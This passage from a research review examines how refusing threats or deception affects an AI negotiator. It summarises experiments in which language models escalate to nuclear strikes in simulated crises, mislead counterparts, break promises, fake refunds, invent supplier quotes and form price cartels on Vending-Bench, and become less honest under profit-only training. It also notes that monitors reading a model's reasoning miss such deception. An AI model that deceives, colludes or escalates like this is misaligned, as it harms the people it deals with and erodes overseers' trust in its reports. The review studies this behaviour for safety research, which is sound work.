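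Once the threat has been made, though, giving in is worth 35 to the principals and refusing loses them 40. They will be tempted to overrule their AI, and a rival that expects them to will not take the policy seriously. As with the limit on what a parliament will ratify, the refusal has to bind the humans as well as the AI. Some researchers would rather make failed threats less harmful, for instance with surrogate goals, which give an AI something unimportant for others to threaten.

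The policy also needs a workable definition of a threat. Suppose a fight is worth 30 units to the rival, and it says that it will fight unless it gets at least 35. It is only describing its fallback, and an AI that refused all further talks would bring about a fight that both sides wanted to avoid. Refusal makes sense when the rival would have no reason to do the harm unless it expected a concession. The untested power stations don't meet this condition, because the rival would build them anyway, so refusing to pay it to stop doesn't discourage it.

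### Hostages and madmen

Some governments have refused to pay ransoms for decades, with mixed results. Patrick Brandt, Justin George and Todd Sandler estimated in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (2016) that successful negotiations by kidnappers encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries. This supports the idea behind the policy, that paying one kidnapper attracts others.

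*To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (Christopher Mellon, Peter Bergen and David Sterman, 2017) reached a less encouraging conclusion about Western hostages. Terrorists did not seem to take citizens of paying countries at disproportionately high rates, and hostages from countries that refused to pay were less likely to come home. The two findings are compatible if kidnappers respond to whether ransoms are profitable in general, but often seize whoever is within reach. A country that refuses to pay would then suffer all the harm from its policy but share the benefit with every other country.

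An AI facing a single rival would keep more of the benefit, since the rival can't mistake it for someone else. But if the first threat were large enough, the AI would have no later chance to establish its reputation. A government can hold to its policy through several failures because kidnappers threaten a few people at a time, and no government has had to do so with its whole population at stake.

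The opposite approach is to appear not to care about disaster. President Nixon reportedly wanted North Vietnam to think he might do anything to end the war, which political scientists call the madman strategy. In *Crazy Like a Fox?*, Roseanne McManus (2021) compared leaders with and without a reputation for madness. She found that the reputation harmed general deterrence, the ability to discourage others from challenging the leader in the first place. It was sometimes harmful in crises too, though it could help under certain conditions.

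One probable reason is that nobody has a reason to concede to an opponent who might attack even after getting what he asked for. A rival that was indifferent to disaster but otherwise predictable would not have this handicap, so it may be able to gain more than the human record suggests.

### Restraint in simulated nuclear crises

Payne's 21 simulated nuclear crises provide the most direct evidence of what an AI loses through restraint. Each pair of the three models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation and forecast the other's move, then each chose a public signal and a private action without seeing the other's choices.

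The models chose among 30 actions described only in words. Payne had ranked these on a scale from −95 for complete surrender, through 450 for a limited nuclear strike, to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. The side with the higher-ranked action gained territory, and a side won the game if it led by five points. In 12 games the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory at the deadline won. The other nine games could run for up to 40 turns.

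| Model | Wins and losses without a deadline | With a deadline | All games against other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then acted with restraint. Its opponents rated its resolve "highly credible" 43% of the time, but they meant its resolve not to retaliate, so they escalated. GPT-5.2 wrote at one point that its opponent probably read restraint as weakness, but it stayed restrained. It also tended to predict milder moves than its opponents then made.

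When games had a deadline, the median of GPT-5.2's highest action per game rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900. In one 12-turn game, Claude led by almost four points on turn 11 and thought GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening because it hadn't carried out an earlier threat. GPT-5.2 then threatened to strike Claude's cities and won.

Predictable passivity seems to have hurt GPT-5.2, rather than having a limit on what it would do. Claude never chose strategic nuclear war, yet it won every game against the other models when there was no deadline. Claude mostly did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but often went well beyond its signals once nuclear weapons were involved. GPT-5.2 kept some limits even when a deadline made it escalate. While behind in a game against Gemini, it ordered several nuclear strikes on military targets and expressly avoided population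 centres. GPT-5.2 reached strategic nuclear war twice, but only because the simulation randomly turned some nuclear actions into more extreme ones.

Restraint was also much less of a disadvantage when both sides practised it. In GPT-5.2's game against itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, and the final difference in territory was about half a point. Claude's game against itself reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and ended after seven.

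Threats did little for any of the models. Payne counted 285 conditional threats, and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn in only 77 cases (27%). He also concluded that counter-escalation was more common than compliance, but this is less certain because the other 73% include opponents who held their position. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and Claude made 34, and their success rates were nearly the same. Gemini came closest to the madman strategy. It described its unpredictability as a tool, matched its actions to its signals only half the time, and finished with the worst record of the three.

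These results fit the idea that a rival will exploit an AI it expects to back down, but they are weak evidence for how much an aligned AI would lose in a negotiation. GPT-5.2's record without deadlines rests on four games. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, such as a threat to the regime's survival, so Payne can't fully separate the effects of time pressure and scenario. The scoring rule is a bigger problem because territory went to whichever side escalated more, so a restrained player had to lose ground. The models also had no prize they could agree to divide, and none chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

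Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward a model for answers that human raters prefer, but the games do not show this. He has no access to OpenAI's training details, and he notes that a difference in the underlying model could also explain the pattern. If he is right, the training had a bad result for overseers. It produced restraint that opponents could exploit in a long crisis and that the model abandoned when a deadline made defeat look certain.

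### Cooperative models in hostile tournaments

An earlier experiment separates cooperation from passivity more clearly. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

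The models made almost 32,000 decisions over seven tournaments. In the first six, they competed with ten hand-coded strategies, and in the last, three models faced just one of these. After every phase, the more successful players multiplied at the expense of the others. Each match had a fixed chance of ending after every round, either 10%, 25% or 75% depending on the tournament. The models knew this chance and the history of the match.

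OpenAI's models cooperated a great deal, which Payne and Alloui-Cros call catastrophic in hostile environments. In one tournament, Google's Gemini drove out OpenAI's model and every other competitor but one. But Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku was even more cooperative than OpenAI's model, and it did better when the two met. So willingness to cooperate can't fully explain OpenAI's losses.

The classic strategy tit for tat shows what else matters. It cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the opponent's previous move. In the language of these tournaments it is "nice", because it starts by cooperating, and also "retaliatory", because it punishes a defection at once. Suppose a match lasts ten rounds:

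| Match | Points |
|---|---|
| Tit for tat against tit for tat | 30:30 |
| Tit for tat against a player that always defects | 9:14 |
| A player that always cooperates against one that always defects | 0:50 |

Against a constant defector, tit for tat falls behind by 5 points in the first round and no further after that, while a player that never retaliates falls behind by 5 points in every round. Most of the second player's loss therefore comes from failing to retaliate, and only a small part from not defecting first.

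Retaliation works only if there is a next round. When a match has a 75% chance of ending after each round, it lasts 1.3 rounds on average, and retaliation usually comes too late. A series of trade deals between AIs would resemble a long match. A single agreement that settled who owns most of the solar system would be closer to a short one, so even a player willing to retaliate could lose a lot by waiting for the other side to defect first.

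The models in these tournaments were small and are now old, with GPT-4o mini among the more advanced. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once. They also instructed every model to maximise its own score, so a cooperative model may have misjudged its opponent rather than sacrificed points for its principles.

### Starting threats, retaliating and self-defence

An AI can refuse to start threatening, refuse to retaliate when its rival has threatened or attacked, or refuse to defend itself and its principals. Each refusal has a different effect in Nash's game, though people who worry that ethics weakens an AI often treat the three as one. In the following cases, the rival has made its usual threat. If the rival carried it out, the aligned AI's side would lose 40 units and the rival would lose 10.

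| What the aligned AI does | Fallbacks (aligned AI, rival) | Aligned AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Never threatens first, but answers with an equal threat | −50, −50 | 50 |
| Never threatens, but protects its side so that the damage would be only 10 | −10, −10 | 50 |
| Never threatens, and protects its side halfway, so that the damage would be 20 | −20, −10 | 45 |
| Never threatens and has no protection | −40, −10 | 35 |

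The loss reaches the full 15 units only if the AI neither retaliates nor defends itself. Each unit of damage it can prevent gains its principals half a unit in the deal. If shelters, spare power stations and guarded farmland cost 5 units and reduced the damage from 40 to 10, the principals would end up with 45 units without threatening anyone.

Only the refusal to threaten first follows clearly from ordinary ethics. An AI that threatened to wreck someone's property or harm people to get a larger share would be committing extortion. But hardly any moral tradition forbids self-defence, and an AI meant to look after its principals would arguably fail them if it left them undefended.

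People disagree about retaliation. Many accept a proportionate response against an attacker but not against bystanders, and the dispute over nuclear deterrence is largely about whether one may threaten an act that it would be wrong to carry out. A misaligned AI is an unusual target because much of what it values is hardware, which an opponent could destroy without killing anyone if the data centres were far from cities. Even then, retaliating after an attack would leave the aligned AI's side another 10 units worse off and restore nothing it had lost. In a single encounter, the principals would have good reason to call off the retaliation, and the rival would know this. Defence doesn't have this problem, since the principals pay for it in advance and have no reason to cancel it during a crisis.

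A rival may mistake defences such as shelters and guards for preparations to attack. Claude recognised this danger in one of Payne's games, where each side seemed to misread the other's defensive moves. Defence also offers no protection against the 1% minority if it really can destroy everything. The majority would then have to rely on its refusal to concede, or stop the minority from acquiring such a weapon.

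## What an AI loses by refusing to deceive

A lie can shift the split as much as a threat can, even though a lie changes only what the other side believes, while a threat changes what will happen if the talks fail. Suppose an AI and a rival are dividing 100 units, and each has a fallback worth 30. If the AI convinces the rival that the AI's fallback is worth 50, the Nash formula gives the AI (100 + 50 − 30) / 2 = 60 units instead of 50. An AI that refuses to deceive loses those 10 units only if the rival would have believed the lie.

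### What a lie can gain

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) illustrates bargaining over hidden values with a kilogram of rice. The buyer could buy the rice on the open market for $2.00, and the seller could sell it there for $1.00. These are their reserve prices, the worst terms each would accept. If each knows the other's reserve price, the Nash solution is to trade at $1.50, which leaves each 50 cents better off.

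If the buyer doesn't know the seller's reserve price, the seller can lie about it. A buyer who believes it is $1.60 expects to settle halfway between $1.60 and $2.00, so the seller gets $1.80 and gains 80 cents. The seller could get the same price by inventing another customer who has offered $1.60, since the buyer would then think the seller could get that much elsewhere. In models where an alternative matters only as an outside option, the buyer would just match the invented offer of $1.60, and the lie would add 10 cents instead of 30.

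A promise that the seller intends to break can earn the seller more than either of these lies. If the buyer pays $1.50 in advance and the seller keeps the rice, the seller gains the full $1.50. The buyer loses $1.50, while a buyer who believed the false reserve price would still gain 20 cents.

Lying can also prevent a deal. If the seller claims to need at least $1.60 and the buyer claims he can't pay more than $1.50, they part without trading and lose the dollar they could have shared. The seller's lie is profitable on average only if it drives away fewer than three buyers in eight. Miceli-Barone and colleagues cite a 1983 proof by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite that when each side knows only its own value, no voluntary procedure that rewards both for telling the truth can guarantee that every worthwhile trade takes place.

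### Honest silence

An honest seller doesn't have to reveal its reserve price. It can ask for $1.95, decline to explain, and turn down lower offers without saying anything false.

Suppose the buyer knows only that the seller's reserve price is either $1.00 or $1.60, and thinks both equally likely. They settle at $1.65, halfway between $2.00 and the buyer's expected reserve price of $1.30.

| What the seller does | Price if it needs $1.00 | Price if it needs $1.60 | Seller's average gain |
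|---|---|---|---|
| Always tells the truth, and the buyer believes it | $1.50 | $1.80 | 35 cents |
| Always stays silent | $1.65 | $1.65 | 35 cents |
| Always claims to need $1.60, and the buyer believes it | $1.80 | $1.80 | 50 cents |
| Always claims to need $1.60, and the buyer ignores it | $1.65 | $1.65 | 35 cents |

Refusing to lie costs this seller 15 cents on average if the buyer is gullible, and nothing if the buyer has learned that sellers always claim to need $1.60. Under the halfway rule, a silent seller and a candid one earn the same on average. If the buyer could instead make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, he would pay a candid seller barely more than its reserve price, but a silent seller could earn more. If he thought there was only a 30% chance that the seller needed just $1.00, he would offer $1.60 to avoid losing the sale, and a seller that needed only $1.00 would gain 60 cents.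 So a rule that an AI must answer every question about its limits can cost much more than a rule that it must not lie.

Silence works only if an honest AI declines to answer questions about its reserve price whatever the answer would be. A seller who needs $1.60 would like to say so, because an honest seller would then get $1.80. But if the AI speaks whenever the truth helps it, the buyer can infer from its silence that it needs only $1.00. Consistent silence sometimes makes both sides lose a deal. If the higher reserve price were $1.80, the buyer would offer a silent seller $1.70, and a seller who needed $1.80 would have to refuse.

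A seller can also signal a high reserve price by holding out, since it loses less by waiting than a seller with more to gain from the sale. Miceli-Barone and colleagues cite Sanford Grossman and Motty Perry's 1986 model of such delays. An aligned AI that always needs nine hours for approval would have trouble using this signal, because its rival couldn't tell whether it was holding out or waiting for approval.

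### Refusing to lie and being easy to fool

Honesty and credulity are separate traits with separate costs, though people who worry that honesty weakens an AI often picture a negotiator with both. Suppose both AIs have a fallback of 30 units, but the rival always claims that its own is 50. A sceptical AI ignores these claims and relies on its own estimate, which is correct, while a credulous one believes them. The table gives the aligned AI's share.

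| Aligned AI | Against a sceptical rival | Against a credulous rival |
|---|---|---|
| Lies and is sceptical | 50 | 60 |
| Honest and sceptical | 50 | 50 |
| Lies and is credulous | 40 | 50 |
| Honest and credulous | 40 | 40 |

An AI loses 10 units by being honest only if its rival is credulous, but by being credulous it loses 10 units against either rival. No ethical rule requires an AI to believe its rival, so principals could in theory have an AI that never lies and is hard to fool. But training a model to be honest might also make it trusting, and only experiments can show whether it does.

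The sceptical AI in this example also has a good estimate of its rival's fallback. Scepticism is harder without one, because if the rival's fallback really were 50, an AI that ignored the claim would demand half and end up in a fight.

### Lies that gained nothing

Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested both traits in simulated sales of cheap groceries. They gave a buyer and a seller random reserve prices that always left room for a deal. In each of up to six rounds, both sides sent a message and a price at the same time. Once the buyer's bid reached the seller's demand, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices. If they made no deal, both received nothing. Each of five language models negotiated against a copy of itself 320 times. Sometimes both sides knew both reserve prices, sometimes only one side did, and sometimes neither did.

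GPT-5.2 then read every negotiation with hidden values and scored it on two scales from 0 to 4. On the honesty scale, 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading but technically true statements, and 2 means withholding information without lying, so an honest but self-interested negotiator would score 2 or more. On the credulity scale, 2 means judging claims critically and 4 means trusting them even against one's own interest.

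Theory predicts that when only one side knows both reserve prices, it will get most of the gains from trade, but the informed side got less than half with every model.

| Model | Informed seller's share of the gains | Informed buyer's share | Honesty of informed seller / buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29% | 32% | 1.09 / 1.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 35% | 1.04 / 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 37% | 1.20 / 1.16 |
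| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 33% | 1.13 / 1.26 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 35% | 1.25 / 1.23 |

The informed sides misled their opponents in most negotiations, and the uninformed sides were slightly too trusting, with credulity scores between 2.25 and 2.69. Yet the uninformed sides did better. Miceli-Barone and colleagues report that the informed sides gave in to their opponents' ambitious price demands, while their own misleading claims weren't credible enough to move the price. Demanding an ambitious price, which requires no false statement, was apparently more effective than misleading the opponent about costs.

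This doesn't show that the same models would have earned as much by telling the truth, because the experiment had no honest group for comparison. The models in the study also differed in average honesty but hardly at all in average earnings. That similarity follows from the design, because a model that bargains with its own copy and nearly always reaches a deal must get close to half on average, however much it lies.

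### Training for profit

In a second stage, Miceli-Barone and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and rewarded it only for its own share of the gains. They trained some versions as buyers, some as sellers, and some in both roles, and they tried two training methods.

A trained buyer that knew the seller's reserve price pushed prices down by about 45% of the available gains, compared with the untrained model. Trained sellers with the same advantage pushed prices up by 35% with one method and 47% with the other. Honesty scores also fell, by 0.35 points for buyers and up to 0.72 for sellers, even though the training did not reward deception. A developer who trains a negotiator only for results can therefore expect it to become less honest.

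Much of the trained model's gain seems to have come from making hard demands of a weak opponent, which an honest AI could do as well. Miceli-Barone and colleagues report that the model's messages stayed bland while its price demands became more extreme. With one of the two methods, trained sellers got an average price above the buyer's reserve price, so the buyers lost money on sales that a more capable opponent would have refused.

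Training also did not reduce credulity, and trained buyers became slightly more trusting when neither side knew the other's value. When both sides used a model trained in both roles, they closed fewer deals, and their combined gains fell by up to 14% of the total available gains.

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with a different kind of learning, in which models rewrote their own instructions. Six language models competed for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile of its true abilities, costs and limits. The client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the bidders claimed, while a second copy of GPT-4o read the profiles and counted false claims. Some bidders had explicit permission to deceive, and others had no instruction about it. After one session, each bidder read the record, including its opponent's pitch, and revised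 its instructions.

The following figures are averages over the six models for contests with a single pitch.

| Instruction | Contests won before rewriting | Contests won after | Turns with deception before | Turns with deception after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to deceive | 7% | 41% | 67% | 76% |
| None | 6% | 37% | 48% | 63% |

On its own, permission to deceive produced more deception but almost no extra wins. In contests with several rounds of argument, where bidders could challenge each other's claims, the recorded win rate with permission was the same or lower in all seven pairings. In the pairing of Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Max, it fell from 80% to 66%.

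Ying and colleagues conclude that agents learn to win by refining their lies, because wins and deception both rose after the rewriting. But in their data, the number of lies seems to matter little. Bidders with permission to deceive did so in 67% of turns before rewriting and won 7% of contests, while bidders without instructions deceived in 63% of turns after rewriting and won 37%. Something else must have improved, perhaps the quality of the lies, or just the quality of the pitch after the bidder had seen a competitor's.

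Ying and colleagues also told some bidders to revise their instructions towards honesty. Gemini 2.5 Pro then won every contest, but its wins can't be credited to honesty, because it still made more than five false claims per session, compared with fewer than four for bidders that had revised without guidance. It did concentrate those claims in fewer turns. When bidders took a strategy developed in one scenario into nine new ones, Gemini and Qwen won all nine after revising towards deception. Qwen won 67% after revising towards honesty, still far above the 11% to 22% for bidders that had revised nothing. This is weak evidence that deception transfers better in general, because there were only nine scenarios and the client couldn't check any claim.

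When asked to judge their own statements, the models recognised all their deceptions in most conditions, but Gemini and Qwen missed about 30% of theirs after revising towards deception. Principals who let their AI lie only to opponents would lose some of the control that corrigibility gives them if this also made the AI report its own conduct less reliably.

### Promises that models break

Breaking a promise is the most profitable lie in the rice example. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how readily models do this, using six games in which several players announce an action in public and then choose in private. In one game, each player starts with five tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pool, which then grows by half and is split equally among all players.

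If three players each promise to contribute all five of their tokens and do so, each ends up with 7.5. If one of them keeps its five tokens instead, the other two players' 10 tokens grow to 15 and are split three ways, so the player who broke the promise ends up with 10. The other two get 5 each, the same as if nobody had contributed. Breaking the promise therefore earns one player 2.5 extra tokens and reduces the others' combined total by 5.

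Nine models faced every possible set of announcements in groups of three to five players. They broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios on average, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Models broke their promises 72.9% of the time when they could gain without hurting the group, but 38.4% of the time when their gain came at the group's expense, as in the token game. Harm to the group therefore made them less likely to break a promise, though other factors may explain part of the gap, because the two opportunities mostly arose in different games.

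Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. For most models, most of this reasoning showed little sign that the model was aware a promise was at stake. An overseer who searched an AI's reasoning for plans to deceive would miss these cases.

The experimenters assigned each model its promise and instructed it to maximise its payout in a game played only once. A model may treat such a promise as part of the puzzle rather than as its own commitment. Shi and colleagues argue that models that break assigned promises would probably also break their own, but people feel more bound by promises they chose to make, and the same may be true of models. The other players were only descriptions in the prompt, so the study measures willingness to break promises, not how much real opponents would have lost by believing them. It still suggests that an aligned AI built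 from current models would need further training to keep its word.

### A year of running a vending machine

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, has tested honesty over a much longer series of negotiations. Its Vending-Bench 2 gives a model $500, a vending machine and one simulated year, with instructions to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the model has to manage stock, set prices and negotiate with suppliers, some of them adversarial. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

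The series attracted attention in February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 set a record of $8,017.59, compared with Gemini 3 Pro's $5,478.16. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* notes that it did so partly by falsely telling a customer that it had processed a refund and by deceiving suppliers about its purchase history. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that in the Arena it formed a cartel and sent competitors to expensive suppliers. The earlier GPT-5.1, by contrast, trusted suppliers too much and once paid one that turned out to have gone out of business.

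GPT-5.5 later out-earned Opus 4.7 in the Arena, although the earlier results had seemed to show that ruthless models earn more. Opus 4.7 invented price quotes from other suppliers and refunded no customers for faulty goods, while GPT-5.5 quoted real prices and paid every refund. GPT-5.5 did join price cartels, but in a later set of matches it refused every invitation to do so.

The next Claude model seemed to support the opposite conclusion. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no instance of the deception found in its predecessors, but much lower earnings than Opus 4.7 when running a business alone. In the Arena, Opus 4.8 lost to both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. It sent fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 did. In one run it paid more than $9,000 for a worthless "membership", not far below the roughly $10,900 Opus 4.7 had on average after a full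 year. Opus 4.7 also talked suppliers down to about half the price Opus 4.8 accepted.

Deceptive behavior reappeared in June with Claude Fable 5, which told a supplier about a lower quote that didn't exist and was the only model to start price-fixing in five Arena matches. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it still finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. When it ran alone, it earned less than Opus 4.7 at every setting Andon Labs tried.

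In July, Claude Opus 5 set a record for a model running a business alone, averaging $11,182 (± $2,094) on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, compared with $10,937 (± $1,181) for Opus 4.7. The $245 difference is too small to mean much given those margins. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented competitor quotes and gave a total of $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs. Opus 5 also broke 11 truces with other models, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 one. According to TechFeed, GPT-5.6 Sol still came first in the Arena with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

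The September results no longer include an honest competitor. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived suppliers, though none fixed prices. Opus 5.5 calculated fake price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 followed a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol won three of their four Arena games and averaged $10,530, against $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. Since all three deceived suppliers, comparing their earnings reveals little about how much money a model loses by being honest.

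### Why the earnings don't isolate honesty

Six Arena comparisons involve models whose reported conduct clearly differed.

| Less deceptive model | More deceptive model | Which earned more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | The less deceptive |
| Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.7 | The more deceptive |
| GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 | The less deceptive |
| Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | The less deceptive |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (fewer broken truces) | Opus 5 | The less deceptive, narrowly |
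| Kimi K3 (fewer broken truces) | Opus 5 | The more deceptive |

The less deceptive model did better in four of the six, but this doesn't show that honesty helped. The same few models appear repeatedly, each result comes from a handful of runs, and the models also differ in general skill. GPT-5.5 may have beaten Opus 4.7 because it was better at setting prices and managing stock, and it might have earned even more by inventing a few quotes.

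Opus 4.8 is the closest example in the series of an honest model doing worse because of its honesty, but most of its failures had other causes. It often left its vending machine mostly empty, priced Coke far above its competitors' prices, and rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run. Andon Labs suspects a memory problem. At its highest reasoning setting, the model used about five times as many reasoning tokens (pieces of text) as Opus 4.7, so it filled its working memory faster and had to compress its notes more than twice as often. At the next setting down, it did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7.

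Opus 4.8 lost money to fraudulent suppliers because it was gullible. An AI that won't invent quotes can still refuse to pay $9,000 for a membership. The higher prices it accepted are harder to interpret. Opus 4.7 may have won some of its discounts by inventing quotes, in which case honesty did cost Opus 4.8 money. But Andon Labs doesn't separate the effect of those lies from the effect of bargaining harder, and GPT-5.5 managed without lying.

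Opus 4.8, though less deceptive, also behaved unethically in these tests. It knowingly joined a price-fixing scheme, raised its main drink prices by about 34%, and threatened a competitor with a price war. Some of its profit therefore came from misconduct, and a model that also refused to collude might have earned less. The truces that Opus 5 broke are also ethically ambiguous. If a truce meant keeping prices high, breaking it was dishonest towards the other models but good for customers.

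The instruction to do whatever it takes makes the models' conduct hard to interpret. Some observers think a model may reasonably treat it as permission to play ruthlessly in a game, as people do in poker. Others reply that many people wouldn't lie to a simulated supplier even if their score depended on it. The models often realised they were in a simulation, and Opus 4.8 sometimes avoided misconduct because it expected to be penalised in the simulation. An AI that is honest for that reason might stop being honest when it expects no penalty.

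A better test would run one model twice against the same opponents, once free to lie and once firmly honest, keeping its memory and other instructions the same. The comparison by Ying and colleagues comes closest, but their bidders lied in at least 84% of single-pitch contests even without permission, so it compares frequent deception with slightly more frequent deception.

How much an AI loses by refusing to deceive depends as much on its opponents as on the AI itself. A simulated supplier that can't check a quote, or a client that sees only sales pitches, is easier to deceive than a misaligned rival of comparable power would be. Such a rival would expect lies and probably test them, so an aligned AI would give up less by refusing to lie. The rival would also lie much better than a fraudulent wholesaler, which makes Opus 4.8's vulnerability to deception more worrying than its honesty.

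## When constraints win trust and allies

A negotiator that never lies or breaks a promise gives up some gains, but others may offer it deals they would refuse a cheat. The philosopher David Gauthier built a theory of morality on this idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compared "straightforward maximisers", who keep an agreement only when it pays, with "constrained maximisers", who keep fair agreements with anyone they expect to do the same. Constrained maximisers refuse to deal with known cheats, so they are harder to exploit. Gauthier argued that they do better overall because more people will cooperate with them, provided others can tell which kind they are.

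He didn't assume that people can read each other perfectly, only that they guess better than chance. Suppose two parties get 2 units each if both keep an agreement and 1 each if they make none. If one cheats, the cheat gets 3 and the victim gets nothing. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, p the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that one of them mistakes a cheat for an honest partner. The average payoffs are then

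constrained maximiser: 1 + r·p − (1 − r)·q

straightforward maximiser: 1 + 2·r·q

Constrained maximisers do better than cheats if p/q is greater than (1 + r)/r, where p is the chance that they recognise each other, q is the chance that a cheat fools them, and r is their share of the population. If they are half the population and recognise each other 90% of the time, they do better only if cheats fool them less than 30% of the time. If they are only a tenth of the population, the limit is about 8%.

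The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that it can be rational to acquire a disposition to act irrationally. Keeping a promise against one's own interests might therefore be irrational, even for someone who benefits from being disposed to keep promises. This matters little to an AI's partners, who only need to know what the AI will do and what its principals will do, since the principals can overrule it.

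Gauthier's argument helps an aligned AI only if it has someone to deal with other than a rival it can't trust. In the example, an AI facing only the cheat recognises it, makes no agreement and gets 1 unit, the same as the cheat.

### Reading the other side's code

Moshe Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before it acts, so each side can see exactly how the other will decide. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical and defects otherwise. Both programs then cooperate, without repeated dealings or a court to enforce an agreement. Neither player gains by submitting a different program, because the other player's program would respond by defecting.

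Tennenholtz also proved that programs of this kind can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself. If each AI can guarantee itself 30 of 100 units by fighting, any split between 30:70 and 70:30 is possible. Readable code therefore makes threats as credible as promises, including a program's threat to fight unless it gets 65 units.

A modern AI is much harder to read than these programs. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted. An inspector with a copy of the weights can compare it with another copy and test the AI in thousands of situations. An inspector who can also examine the hardware may be able to confirm that the tested version is the one in use. But the tests can't establish what the AI would do in a situation it could tell apart from a test.

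AI 2027, a fictional scenario by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, points out that a company can train a model on written principles but can't check whether the model has really adopted them. In the story, developers make progress on this problem by building models that reason in English, which people can read. Readable reasoning is weaker evidence with real models, because a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision.

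Physical facts are easier to verify than honesty. In discussing a possible treaty between the United States and China, AI 2027 describes switched-off chips as the easiest thing to inspect. Tamper-resistant monitors could also report what working chips are doing. Either country might hide a data centre, but a hidden site with 5% of the original computing power could do research only about 5% as fast. Partners could therefore rely on a promise to limit computing power sooner than on a promise to be honest.

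Letting a rival inspect the aligned AI also has drawbacks. With a copy of its weights, the rival could try out offers until it found the lowest one the AI would accept, and refusing to reveal a reserve price would no longer protect the AI. The inspection's findings might also be out of date by the next day if the principals retrained the AI.

### When a third party can choose sides

Suppose the two AIs are again dividing 100 units, and a fight would destroy 40 of them. A country with many rocket launch sites could support either AI, and the AI it supports would win a fight 70% of the time. The supported AI's fallback would be 0.7 × 60 = 42 units, and its rival's would be 18. The Nash formula then gives them 62 and 38, so either AI would get 24 more units if the country supported it instead of its rival.

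The aligned AI promises the country 15 units after the deal. The country thinks there is a 0.9 probability that the principals will honour the promise, so it values the offer at 13.5. It gives the rival's promises a probability of only 0.5, so the rival must promise more than 27 to beat that. But a rival that intended to give the country 28 units would keep only 34, fewer than the 38 it could have without the country's support. The table shows the results if both sides keep their promises.

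| What the country does | Aligned AI | Rival | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Joins the aligned AI for 15 units | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Joins the rival for 28 units | 38 | 34 | 28 |
| Trusts both equally, so they bid up to 24 | 38 | 38 | 24 |

If the country trusted both AIs equally, they would outbid each other until neither gained from winning its support, and each would end up with 38 units. Being trusted more therefore gains the aligned AI 9 units.

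A rival that planned to cheat could promise much more, since it wouldn't expect to deliver. But larger promises are harder to believe, as with the promises of orbital sites. If the country's trust in the rival fell by one percentage point for every unit promised above 15, the country would never value the rival's promise at more than about 10.6 units, less than the aligned AI's offer.

The rival could avoid the problem by paying 14 units in advance. The aligned AI's trustworthiness gives it an advantage only when partners have to wait for something. The rival could threaten the country instead of paying it, so a potential ally has to believe that the aligned AI can both pay and protect it.

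### Reputation among AI merchants

The Vending-Bench results couldn't isolate the effect of honesty on earnings. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a narrower question in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*: whether a reputation system can make AI sellers more honest. In their simulated marketplace, language models wrote listings for products from real catalogues. The platform couldn't check the listings and saw only customer complaints, some of them mistaken.

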